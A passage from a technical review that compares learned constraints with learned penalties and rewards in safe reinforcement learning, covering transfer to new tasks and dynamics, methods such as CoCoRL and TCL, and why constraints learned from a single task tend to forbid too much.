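| Target, with the penalty | 2.1 − 1.1 = 1.0 | 0.9 | unsafe path |

In the source, the agent gains 1 by breaking the rule, and a penalty of 1.1 is enough. In the target it gains 1.2.

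Now suppose the learner had stored a cost of 0.1 on the unsafe state, with a threshold of zero. The multiplier has to exceed 10 in the source and 12 in the target before the agent gives up the unsafe path. The training algorithm finds a large enough multiplier in each setting. Under a hard constraint, the stored cost therefore only has to be positive in the right places, whereas a penalty also has to be the right size.

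An appendix gives a version with dynamics. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a grid two squares wide and five high, and earns 10 for reaching the top left corner. It must not enter the middle square of the left column. The discount factor γ is 0.7, and the learner has put a penalty of 3 on the forbidden square. On the square just below the forbidden one, the robot has to choose between going through it and going around it.

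| | Go straight up | Step right and go round |
|---|---|---|
| Source (goal pays 10) | −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 | 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.4 |
| Target (goal pays 20, some moves random) | −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 5.78 = 4.05 |

The penalty fails in the target mainly because of the new reward. Even without the random moves, the way round would be worth 4.8 there, still well below 6.8. Any penalty above about 2.5 explains the demonstrations in the source, but by the same arithmetic, a penalty has to exceed about 5.75 to work in the target.

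### Would a larger penalty have held?

An obvious objection to both examples is that a penalty of 10 explains the demonstrations just as well as 1.1 or 3, and would have kept the agent safe in both targets. The theorem that Yue and colleagues prove about penalties is compatible with this, because it doesn't imply that every penalty fails. Under the theorem, a given penalty fails, roughly, when the change of setting raises the value of the forbidden action, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin the penalty had created.

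For hard constraints the objection is largely right. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study deterministic systems in which there is a limit to how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. They prove that some finite penalty is always large enough to make the agent both safe and as successful as any safe agent can be. Any larger penalty works too. It doesn't make the agent more timid, because an agent that never fails never pays it. (This also covers a case that the usual theorem about multipliers leaves out, since a threshold of zero leaves no room for a margin.)

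How large the penalty must be depends on the setting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a simple formula for an agent that stays in an unsafe state for ever once it enters one, and pays C at every step there. The agent always chooses safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step and H is the longest time that unavoidable failure can take to arrive. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, C must exceed 1.9. If the highest reward rises to 15, C must exceed 28. If instead H rises to 50, perhaps because the robot is heavier and takes longer to stop, C must exceed 193. A penalty that was generous in the source may therefore be far too small in the target, even if the task reward has not changed.

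One could set a very large penalty, such as a million, but Massiani and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed a well-known constrained learning algorithm, so these problems are not always severe.

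*ROSARL* (2023) drops thresholds, partly because constrained methods often set them so high that violations remain frequent. It instead derives a penalty that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and its agents outperformed the baselines on continuous control tasks. But the agent estimates this penalty during training from the rewards and dynamics it encounters, much as a multiplier adapts to a new setting. A penalty fails to transfer when it is fixed in the source and never revised.

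A penalty of 10 would thus have been fine, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it to 1.1, because they set only a lower limit on the penalty. Choosing a safe size requires knowing something about the target.

Ignoring the size of a cost also has a drawback. A learned cost function is never exact, and with a threshold of zero, a tiny positive cost on a harmless square bans that square. A small penalty there would barely reduce the agent's return. Errors in the learned function tend to make a hard constraint forbid too much and a fixed penalty permit too much.

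### What the safety guarantee covers

The guarantee for learned costs depends on an action's reward advantage, which is how much more reward the agent would get by taking that action once and then following the demonstrator's policy than by following that policy throughout. If an action has a positive advantage but the demonstrator never takes it, every cost function that fits the demonstrations must mark it as costly.

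Yue and colleagues define G as the set of state-action pairs whose advantage is positive under both the demonstrator's policy in the source and the best safe policy in the target. They prove in their safety lemma that, under a hard constraint, any cost function that fits the source demonstrations prevents the agent from taking any action in G in the target, provided the estimation error is small enough.

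The lemma doesn't apply where breaking the rule would have gained the demonstrator nothing. Suppose the floor in front of the office printer is wet, but the demonstrator only ever fetches coffee from the other end of the building. The quickest route to the coffee already avoids the printer, so the demonstrations give the learner no reason to infer that the wet floor is off limits. If the robot's next task is to collect a printout, it would gain by crossing the wet floor, and neither a learned constraint nor a learned penalty would prevent it.

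The theory assumes only that G is not empty, so a single shared state-action pair would satisfy it. A user can't easily check how much of the danger G covers, because that requires knowing the true constraint in the target. The guarantee does establish that a higher reward can't override a constraint learned in the right place. But whether the demonstrations revealed all the right places depends on how much reward violations would have gained in the source.

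### More data, and a limit on new dynamics

Learning a cost appears to require more data than learning a penalty. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action and observe both the next state and what the demonstrator would do. Their upper limit on the number of queries is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for penalties and 1/(1 − γ)⁶ for costs. The ratio, 1/(1 − γ)², is about 11 at γ = 0.7, 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

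The constraint learner uses the extra queries to estimate the reward advantage. A penalty learner only has to make the demonstrator's actions look best, while a constraint learner also has to decide whether each action the demonstrator avoided would have yielded more reward, which is hard when the difference is close to zero. However, both query counts are upper limits, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the real requirements differ by as much.

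When it comes to how well the agent does its task in the target, the dynamics come back in. Every cost function that fits the demonstrations has the form

c(s, a) = A(s, a) ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where A is the reward advantage, ζ is any function that is never negative, and V is some function of the state. The terms in V are potential shaping with the sign reversed, and P is the source dynamics. A learned cost can therefore absorb the dynamics of its source just as a learned reward can. (*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that learned constraints mark the states from which the source system can no longer avoid failure, rather than the failures themselves.)

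If the true constraint is the same in both settings, the learned cost is ε-transferable with

ε = (2/η) × max{ d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/σ }.

Here d measures the error in the learned cost, θ is the largest angle between the shaping directions of the two dynamics, and ε₁ is the loss under the new reward with the old dynamics. Similar angles appeared in the guarantees for learned rewards. When the dynamics are identical, θ is zero and only the second part remains.

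The constants η and σ depend on the problem. For a grid of 49 squares with eight actions and γ = 0.7, σ is far below one millionth, so even a tiny ε₁ makes the bound numerically useless. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every permitted state with some minimum probability. The theorem is best read as showing that transfer depends on the error in the cost, the change in dynamics and the change in reward.

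### Tests on four maps and a running robot

The main experiment used four seven-by-seven grid maps on which the agent could move in eight directions. The targets had twice the source's share of random moves and gave 2 to 15 times as much reward at the goal. In the source, the penalty learner reached good performance sooner, as the theory predicts. In the target, its agents entered forbidden squares on all four maps, while agents with the learned cost functions ended with costs near zero and rewards close to those of the best safe policy.

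The result supports the argument, but the test is hard for penalties to pass. Only the goal square gives a reward, so multiplying that reward by 15 has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing the penalty by 15. A penalty 15 times larger than the original task required would have passed, apart from any effect of the extra random moves.

The learned costs were also much larger than the learned penalties. On the four maps, the largest costs ranged from about 2.5 to 15, while the penalties stayed within about half a unit of zero. The published settings also seem to cap the multiplier at 1. If so, the agent could not have compensated for a small cost by raising the multiplier, and much of the constraint's advantage came from the size of the learned costs. The comparison lacks two baselines that would have settled this. One is the same penalty multiplied by about 20, and the other is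 the penalty reused as a cost with a new multiplier, as Hugessen and colleagues propose.

The test in a continuous environment used the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that must not run backward past a certain point. For the target environment, Yue and colleagues raised all rewards by 10% and added random noise to the robot's observations. The penalty learner, the basic version from Hugessen's group, again learned to avoid violations sooner in the source environment. After transfer, its agents broke the rule, while agents using the learned cost followed it better.

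The experiment had only three random seeds and changed both the rewards and the noise at once. A 10% increase in all rewards can outweigh a penalty only if the penalty's margin was less than 10%, so either the penalty was barely large enough to begin with or the noise caused the failure. Noise affects a robot near a boundary under any form of the rule, because the robot may misjudge its position.

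### Rules that allow some violations

Under a soft constraint the safety lemma no longer holds, because the constraint doesn't forbid any single action outright. The agent can stay within the limit even if it enters a state that counts heavily toward it, as long as it gets there late enough, because discounting reduces how much the state counts.

Yue and colleagues show that learned costs still have one advantage by separating what changes between source and target. Under a penalty, the value of a forbidden action depends on the task reward, the dynamics and the policy the agent follows afterwards. The action's expected total cost depends only on the dynamics and the policy. A higher reward may give the agent more incentive to take the action, but it doesn't change how much cost a given policy incurs, and the threshold applies to that cost.

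They tested this on their first map with a threshold of 0.015, changing only the reward at the goal. The learned penalty kept the agent within the threshold when the goal reward was 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but not when it was 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The learned cost kept the agent within the threshold at all of these rewards.

A learned cost under a soft constraint can fail when the dynamics change, as another of their examples shows. The true cost of entering a square is 1 and the threshold is 0.8 (leaving out a discount that applies equally to all the numbers). The demonstrator avoids the square. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this, since it is also above the threshold. In the target, the robot slips sideways in one attempt out of ten and so misses the square. The expected cost of heading for it is then 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 under the learned function, which is below the threshold, but the true expected cost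 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is above it. The learned function therefore allows a move that the true constraint forbids. With soft constraints, the size of the learned cost relative to the threshold does matter.

A fixed penalty has a more basic problem with soft constraints, which a larger penalty doesn't solve. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay put for no reward, or take a risky action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The constraint allows the risky action with a probability of at most 0.1, and the best policy takes it with exactly that probability. The agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer a probability of 0.1 to any other.

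A multiplier alone would lead to the same tie. Constrained learning algorithms avoid this by combining policies. The algorithm Kim and colleagues use chooses at random among all the policies it produced as the multiplier rose and fell, and the average cost of that mixture is close to the threshold.

The difficulty also arises outside robotics. *Position* (2025), which argues for using constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning generally, describes a problem that no penalty coefficient solves. In one of its experiments, no coefficient in a sweep across six orders of magnitude produced exactly the required level of 70%. The closest one that satisfied the constraint gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for training with a multiplier.

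### One penalty for several tasks

Lindner and colleagues prove two results about IRL under constraints, both using an example with one state and two actions. In a concrete version, a delivery robot picks corridor A or B for each trip, and neither corridor may carry more than half the trips. The only policy that satisfies this rule is to toss a fair coin each time.

Their first proposition is that in some constrained problems, every reward that IRL could return also makes an unsafe policy optimal. Here, a reward that makes the coin toss optimal must assign both corridors the same value, because otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the more valuable one. But then always taking A is also optimal, and that breaks the rule.

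The second proposition concerns two tasks that share a constraint. Without further assumptions, there may be no single penalty function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal in both tasks, even if the learner knows both task rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for either corridor in the first task, but 0 for A and 1 for B in the second. The coin toss is optimal only if the penalty makes the corridors equally attractive. The penalty must therefore be the same for both corridors in the first task and 1 higher for B than for A in the second, so no fixed penalty works in both.

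Both proofs rely on soft constraints. If the constraint were hard, such as never using corridor B, one large enough penalty on B would work for any set of tasks with bounded rewards. The practical problem with hard constraints is again choosing the size of the penalty. Lindner's group suspects that penalties of the wrong size caused many of the violations when they transferred IRL penalties to new driving tasks.

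Kim and colleagues reply that the second proposition doesn't apply to their method, because the method scales the learned constraint separately for each task. This works in the corridor example. If the shared cost is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the multiplier is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, the corridors are equally attractive in both tasks.

The reply works for two tasks but can fail when a third is added. If the third task gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the same cost function would need a multiplier of −1 to make the corridors equally attractive, and multipliers can't be negative. The shared cost limits the use of B but not of A, and no single cost of this kind can limit both. Two cost functions, one for each corridor and each with its own multiplier in every task, solve all three tasks. Kim's method learns one shared cost function, so the proposition as stated doesn't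 apply to it, but the method would fail on this extended version.

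## How do constraints and learned rewards compare on new tasks?

Few studies have compared a learned constraint with a learned reward by giving agents a new task. In those that have, the agents with constraints generally did better. But one of the two main studies added the learned rewards to the new task's reward without rescaling them, and in the other, the constraint that did better was itself a learned reward with a threshold.

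### How safe demonstrations become a constraint

Yue and colleagues' constraint learner requires the demonstrators' task reward as input. Lindner and colleagues developed Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which works without it. CoCoRL learns from demonstrators who pursue different goals but obey the same rules, such as drivers who take different exits under the same speed limit.

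The designer first chooses features, which measure whatever the rules might depend on. Suppose there are two: one equals 1 whenever a car is too fast, and the other equals 1 whenever it is too close to the car in front. CoCoRL describes each driver by the expected total of each feature,

f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Without discounting, dividing these totals by the length of the trip gives the shares of the trip that the driver spends speeding and tailgating. Suppose there are three demonstrators, and the true rules, which the algorithm doesn't receive, allow each behavior for up to 20% of the trip.

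| Driver | Too fast | Too close |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 |
| Hurried | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pushy | 0 | 0.2 |

A limit on expected cost is a linear inequality in these shares, so if two policies satisfy it, any mixture of them does too. For example, someone who tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive like the hurried driver or the pushy one has shares of 0.1 and 0.1, which is within the rules. The possible mixtures make up the convex hull of the demonstrations, which here is the triangle with the three drivers at its corners, so every policy in the triangle is safe.

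A standard geometric algorithm then finds the sides of the triangle and writes each one as an inequality. Two of them only require that the shares are not negative. The third is

too fast + too close ≤ 0.2.

This is a constraint of the usual form, with the sum of the two features as its cost and a threshold of 0.2. Finally, a constrained learning algorithm maximises the new task's reward subject to all three inequalities.

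The triangle covers only half of the truly safe region, which is a square. A driver with shares of 0.15 and 0.15 obeys both rules but is outside the triangle. A fourth demonstration at 0.2 and 0.2 would extend the hull to the whole square. But if the data include this fourth driver and not the careful one, the third inequality becomes "too fast + too close ≥ 0.2", which forbids perfect driving, because nothing in the data shows that speeding is bad rather than compulsory.

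Without further information, no method can safely allow a policy outside the hull, because Lindner and colleagues prove that some set of rules fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. They also prove that the loss of return shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but only if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal and the new reward comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. For a new kind of task, the theorems therefore guarantee safety but not a good return.

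CoCoRL's safety proof doesn't use the dynamics. If the true rules depend only on the features, any policy whose feature totals lie in the hull also obeys them in a new environment, though such a policy may not exist there. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* points out that arguments for transfer often implicitly assume features that don't depend on the dynamics. In CoCoRL, the designer has to supply such features.

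The algorithm also has to estimate the feature totals from recordings. With four features, four constraints, 200 demonstrators and γ = 0.9, the group's bound requires about 77,000 recordings of each demonstrator to keep the error in every cost below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but it isn't feasible to record human drivers enough times to get the formal guarantee.

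### New goals and new dynamics on a grid

The first experiments used 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells. Four constraints with random thresholds restricted how often the agent could visit the limited cells. Fixed penalties are poorly suited to soft constraints like these.

The group compared CoCoRL with three versions of IRL. Average IRL infers a separate reward for each demonstrator and adds their average to the new task's reward, on the assumption that the individual goals roughly cancel out. Shared Reward IRL splits each inferred reward into an individual part and a shared part, and carries over only the shared part. Known Reward IRL learns only a shared penalty.

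The three tests each used 100 random seeds. The first kept the grid and the distribution of rewards, the second introduced new goals, and the third transferred constraints from a grid where a fifth of moves were random to one where every move succeeded. In all three, CoCoRL's agents satisfied the constraints and approached the return of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The IRL agents generally earned less and broke the constraints. They came closest to safe behaviour in the first test, where two of the three versions eventually became safe but earned less than a safe agent could. The third, Known Reward IRL, earned a high return but was unsafe.

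However, the baseline that picks the best demonstrated policy did exactly as well as CoCoRL on both old and new goals. On these grids, the features record how often the agent takes each action in each cell, so every reward is linear in them. With a linear reward, the highest return in a hull is always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. CoCoRL therefore cannot beat the best demonstration as long as the dynamics stay the same. The result shows that IRL failed, but it does not show that learning a constraint was any better than keeping the old policies.

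The third test does show a gain. The old policies became unsafe once the random moves stopped, probably because an agent heading for a limited cell now reached it more often. CoCoRL trained a new policy under the learned limits and stayed safe. Removing the random moves probably helped, because an agent whose moves always succeed can still choose a random move a fifth of the time and so visit each cell as often as a demonstrator did. Transfer in the opposite direction would have been a harder test, because an agent on a noisy grid can't remove the noise.

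### Driving straight on after watching others turn

The second set of experiments used a driving simulator with a four-way crossing. The demonstrators were computer-controlled cars, each with its own exit and its own preferences about speed and heading. Four shared constraints limited speeding and driving too close to 20% of steps each, leaving the road to 10%, and collisions to 5%. (A limit that permits collisions in one step out of 20 is a safety rule only in the technical sense.)

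The transfer tests changed either the task, from turning to going straight, or the traffic, from defensive to aggressive. Each setting had five random seeds.

CoCoRL's violations were low throughout, and its returns were high with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the hull was sometimes so small that the optimiser, which tries random policies and refines the best ones, found none inside it. The car then stood still by default, which explains part of the low violations with few demonstrations. But whenever the optimiser did find a policy inside the hull, that policy obeyed the true constraints.

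The IRL agents earned decent returns and usually avoided crashes, which also lowered their reward. They ignored the rules that conflicted with their reward, such as the speed limit and the required distance to other cars. They broke the rules far more often when the penalty was combined with the new reward for going straight.

Picking the best demonstrated policy worked better than CoCoRL in the source setting, since it used the demonstrators' own controllers and needed no search. It failed in both transfers, because none of the demonstrators had gone straight on and their policies were unsafe in aggressive traffic.

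### Can the hull go beyond the demonstrations?

Kim and colleagues criticise CoCoRL for treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They argue that this forces the agent to replay what the demonstrators did, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Their criticism is correct for the grids with unchanged dynamics.

The driving result seems to contradict them, because the car went straight although no demonstrator had, and no mixture of left and right turns is a straight drive. This was possible because Lindner's group built the hull from only four features: speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. The hull allows a straight drive if the drive's values for these features fall within the range that the demonstrators covered.

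The simulator's full list of nine features also records which exit the car takes. In demonstrations of left and right turns, the feature for going straight is always zero. A hull built from all nine features would have required that feature to stay at or very near zero, which would have forbidden the new task. The group notes that its method also works with the full list if there are more demonstrations and they are more diverse, but more left and right turns would not have helped here.

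Kim's criticism is therefore correct only about what the features describe. CoCoRL can transfer to a new task if someone already knows which features the rules concern, and in the driving test that person also knew that the exit didn't matter. Kim's own method avoids the hull by learning from many tasks with known rewards, so it relies on a different kind of prior knowledge.

Other methods that learn shared rules without known rewards can have the same difficulty with unseen behaviour. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, group demonstrators by preference and learn a reward for each group. Their algorithm then forbids an unvisited cell if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely. They tested it on a 6×6 grid with ten demonstrations from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks.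 The algorithm correctly identified the water as forbidden, but also forbade several harmless cells that neither walker had visited.

### A learned reward with a threshold

The method in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, transferable constraint learning (TCL), starts from a learned reward. It uses IRL to infer a reward r that explains all of the demonstrator's behaviour, and splits it into two parts:

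r = r_task + r_residual.

The designer specifies which features the task part may use. When a robot carries an object on a tray, for instance, these are the positions of the tray and the goal. TCL looks for the task reward that uses only these features and whose policy is closest to the policy for the whole reward. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. TCL thus attributes as much of the behaviour as possible to the task, and whatever remains, such as keeping the object upright, becomes the residual.

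For a new task, TCL uses c = −r_residual as the cost and sets the threshold ξ to the highest cost at any step of the demonstrations, so that everything demonstrated is allowed. It then trains an agent on

r_new − λ(c − ξ)

and adjusts the multiplier λ for the new task. The learned object is a scalar reward, and it becomes a constraint only when the algorithm adds the threshold and the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues suggest a similar reuse of learned penalties, and the driving study could have tried it with its IRL penalties.

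Both steps can go wrong. A single careless moment in the demonstrations raises the threshold for every later task. If a rule concerns the same features as the task, the rule may become part of the learned task reward. For example, a rule to keep the tray away from the edge of a table depends on the tray's position, so TCL might treat it as part of the old task and not apply it to new ones.

### Trays, walls and wiping

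The developers tested TCL on three simulated tasks in two dimensions, with 32 demonstrations for each.

| Task | Rule | Test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an object on a tray | Tilt the object by no more than 15° | 6,000, with three types of object |
| Following a wall | Stay between 0.10 and 0.15 units from the wall | 100 randomly curved walls |
| Wiping a surface | Press with a force of at least 0.8 | 100 randomly curved surfaces |

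All the tray demonstrations used a bar-shaped object. Half of the 6,000 tests had start and goal positions similar to those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random ones.

The researchers wrote a task reward for the five baselines, whereas TCL had to infer one. Two baselines came from adversarial imitation and adversarial IRL, one limited each feature to the range seen in the demonstrations, and two were neural constraint learners.

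TCL had the lowest violation rate in the new environments on all three tasks, and its agents usually reached the goal. On the tray task, where success meant bringing the tray and object to the goal with the object upright, it succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs. The next best method was the constraint learner from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The gap between the two was largest, at 72%, with new objects on the tray. In that condition, the runner-up succeeded in at most 17% of runs if the gap is in percentage points, or at most 52% if it is a relative improvement. The adversarial methods did worst, apparently because they penalised too many harmless states and actions.

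The runner-up had also learned a constraint, so having one was not enough. TCL's developers think the difference came from separating the rule from the task, and they checked this in 100 simple reaching environments where they knew both true rewards. TCL's learned residual was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it. Gui and colleagues found that learned rewards also transferred much better when the algorithm summarised dynamics and goals separately.

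The developers also tried TCL on a real robot arm. From 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the arm learned to carry a T-shaped one without tilting it far. The demonstrations came from a program that had trained on the arm for six hours, and learning from them took another two. In a second trial, a constraint learned in simulation let the arm move a ball along a curved, 3D-printed wall at the right distance. The developers show successful runs but give no success counts, so the method can work on a real arm, but how reliably is unknown.

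### Were the comparisons fair?

In both studies, the constraint methods and the reward methods learned from the same demonstrations, but their prior knowledge is harder to compare. CoCoRL was given neither the rewards nor the dynamics, and Known Reward IRL was given more information than CoCoRL and still failed. But in the driving test, the designers had already chosen the four features that the rules were about. TCL was given only slightly less information than the methods it was compared with, because knowing that the task depends on the positions of the tray and the goal already provides most of the task reward.

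In the driving study, both methods trained new policies for the target, and IRL had plenty of computing time, about 20 hours per experiment compared with five for CoCoRL. The comparison was unfair because the IRL penalty kept the weight it had in the source, while CoCoRL's optimiser looked for a policy within the learned limits on each new task. A fairer test would have rescaled the penalty until the new policy's total penalty was no greater than the demonstrators'.

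A penalty rescaled for each task amounts to a constraint. The experiment therefore supports adjusting the weight of a learned rule on each new task, but it is little evidence about whether a constraint is easier to learn than a reward.

TCL's evaluation lacks a baseline that adds the same residual to the new reward as a fixed penalty, with no threshold and no new multiplier. If that baseline had done as well as TCL, splitting the reward would explain TCL's whole advantage, and if it had failed, the threshold and multiplier would explain part of it.

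Neither study gave the reward learners demonstrations from several kinds of dynamics, the method Villin and colleagues use to make rewards transferable. On the noisy grid, for instance, all the demonstrations came from one level of noise. The tests with new dynamics therefore compare constraints with a rather weak form of reward learning.

Some of the new tasks also test transfer better than others. Going straight on after demonstrations of turns is the best test in either study, because no old policy solves it. New goals on a grid are much weaker evidence, since old policies did just as well. In TCL's tests, the new task was always to reach another position, and the main challenge was a new object or a new curve.

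### More recent comparisons

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), two of whom had also worked on TCL, ran a broader comparison in *ILCL*. They tested their method, which learns a temporal-logic constraint, against TCL, two other constraint learners and two IRL methods that divide behaviour into phases. The four tasks were avoiding blue regions until reaching a green one, visiting regions in a set order, wiping a surface, and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. All the methods received the features relevant to the constraint, and the IRL methods also received features for the task reward.

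The researchers then trained new policies in environments with different layouts, surfaces or hole angles. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, although it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. All the other methods, including TCL, broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for an IRL method on the wiping task, which broke it less often only because the robot frequently got stuck at the start. The measure is strict, as a run counts as a violation if it contains a single bad step.

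TCL and the other two constraint learners judge each moment separately, so they cannot represent a rule that contains "until". Many of the baselines had already failed in the source environments. Their poor results in new environments are therefore largely due to not having learned the rule, and are weak evidence of how well a reward with the right memory would transfer.

Constraint learners keep improving, but researchers still often test them only on the original task. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations and use it to simulate small changes to the demonstrator's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the algorithm assumes the resulting route violates a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

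In four mazes, the unsafe regions that this method predicted overlapped with the true ones by 71% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), compared with 43% and 38% for two other methods. Zhang and colleagues also tested IQ-Learn, an imitation method that produces a policy but no explicit constraint. In one maze, IQ-Learn broke the rule in 0.1% of steps but reached the goal from only five of 20 starting points. A planner with the learned constraint reached it from about 18, but broke the rule in 8.5% of steps. These tests kept the demonstrators' goal and reward. The planner also computed a new route from each starting point, while IQ-Learn used its learned policy unchanged.

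## Why do constraints learned from one task forbid too much?

CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe by design. Many other constraint learners tend to do the same when they learn from a single task, because forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do fits the demonstrations perfectly. Nobody notices the mistake in the source setting, since the agent completes its task and breaks no rules. The mistake causes problems when a new task leads through a place that is safe but that the demonstrator had no reason to visit.

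### One route across a small grid

Suppose a robot has to get from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column on a three-by-three grid of tiles, and each move carries a penalty of 1. The centre tile is wet, and the learner doesn't know that the robot must stay off it. The direct route takes two moves, but the demonstrator takes four to go through the top row.

Scobee and Sastry assume that a demonstrator is slightly random and takes each permitted route with a probability proportional to eᴿ, where R is the total reward of the route. If the learner forbids a set of tiles C, the probability of N demonstrations is

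e^(R₁ + … + R_N) / Z(C)ᴺ,

where Z(C) adds up eᴿ over all the routes that C leaves open. The rewards are known, so the learner can raise this probability only by closing routes, and the only ones it must leave open are those in the demonstrations. Nine routes on the small grid never enter a tile twice. Counting only these, the probabilities are as follows.

| Forbidden tiles | Open routes | One demonstration, round the top | Two demonstrations, one round the top and one round the bottom |
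|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7% | 0.5% |
| Centre | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Centre and bottom row | 1 | 100% | 0% |

After one demonstration, the best explanation forbids the bottom row as well as the centre. A robot with this constraint copies the demonstration exactly. If its next task is to take a parcel to the bottom right corner, it can't, because the goal is on a forbidden tile.

The second demonstration rules this explanation out because it takes a different route, and the true constraint becomes the best explanation. Ten more trips round the top would have strengthened the case for the wrong constraint, since the true one would then give all eleven demonstrations a probability of only 0.05%, while the wrong one would still give 100%. If the lower detour were much longer than the upper one, a competent demonstrator would hardly ever take it, so recording more trips would probably not help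 and the demonstrator would need a different task.

A learner that can forbid individual moves has even more freedom. Scobee and Sastry point out that if it may forbid any state-action pair, the best solution always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. On the small grid, this would rule out the journey back, even after both demonstrations.

### How algorithms arrive at this solution

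Algorithms that never compute this probability can also forbid too much. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because many training methods reward an agent for acting somewhat randomly, so the agent occasionally enters every state it can reach. The constraint learner searches for a cost that is high for the agent and low for the demonstrator, so it improves its objective slightly by putting a cost on each state that only the agent enters.

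Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, prove that an idealised learner of this kind succeeds in the source setting. The learner alternates between training the best policy under the current constraint and changing the constraint so that the policies found so far exceed the threshold while the demonstrator stays within it. If only one policy earns the demonstrator's return, the agent ends up behaving just like the demonstrator. Intuitively, they explain, this is because every other policy becomes infeasible in the long run. The proof therefore relies on the same process that makes the constraint useless in other settings.

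Their practical algorithm simplifies the second step, which loses the guarantee, and stops once the agent behaves similarly enough. On two grids and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole, its constraints had a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for two other methods. So a learner doesn't have to reach the extreme solution.

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour how much a learned constraint wrongly forbids. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* tries to avoid forbidding too much by treating the states that only the agent visits as unlabelled instead of unsafe. It then marks as unsafe those that are farther than a chosen distance from any demonstration. A distance near zero would forbid almost everything the demonstrations did not visit, and the paper acknowledges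 that the choice can be tricky. In a test where a robot arm had to move around tall cylinders, two versions of the method found 94% and 99.9% of the truly forbidden points, but only 48% and 42% of the points they forbade were truly forbidden. The agents broke the rule in less than 0.5% of steps, and this low rate did not reveal how many safe points were forbidden.

### One constraint for several tasks

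Kim and colleagues' remedy is to learn a single constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. The tasks share their dynamics and their safety rule, and each has its own known reward. The method, multi-task inverse constraint learning, is a game in which one player per task chooses a policy and a single opponent chooses the cost function c. For K tasks, the problem is

max over c, min over π¹ … πᴷ, max over λ¹ … λᴷ of Σₖ [ J(π_Eᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) − J(πᵏ, rᵏ − λᵏc) ],

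which is the earlier single-task problem summed over the tasks, with a separate multiplier λᵏ for each. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with a cost function under which every demonstrator is safe.
2. For each task, train an agent to maximise the task's reward under the current cost function, with a threshold of zero.
3. Choose a new cost function that makes the agents trained so far as costly as possible compared with the demonstrators, adding up the difference over all the tasks. An extra term keeps the cost function from changing too abruptly.
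4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the cost function that does best on validation data.

The sum in step 3 prevents the learner from forbidding too much. Suppose a demonstrator in a second task on the small grid delivers a parcel to the bottom right corner along the bottom row. A cost on those tiles may still help to explain the first task, but it now makes the second task's demonstrator look unsafe. The centre is the only tile that agents enter but demonstrators never do.

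For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that an agent trained under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and, after enough rounds, violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the demonstrator does. The constraint that forbids the whole bottom row also meets this guarantee. They need assumptions about the variety of tasks to prove anything about new rewards.

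### How many tasks would be enough?

Their first result gives conditions for recovering the true constraint exactly, up to its scale. A policy can be described by a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, showing how often it takes that action in that state. The constraint is a linear inequality in these numbers, so its boundary is flat, like a plane in three dimensions. It takes three points to fix such a plane, and as many points as there are state-action pairs to fix this boundary. Each point is a demonstrator's policy. All the demonstrators must be optimal, none of their policies may be a mixture of the others, and each demonstrator must have been able to earn more reward without the constraint.

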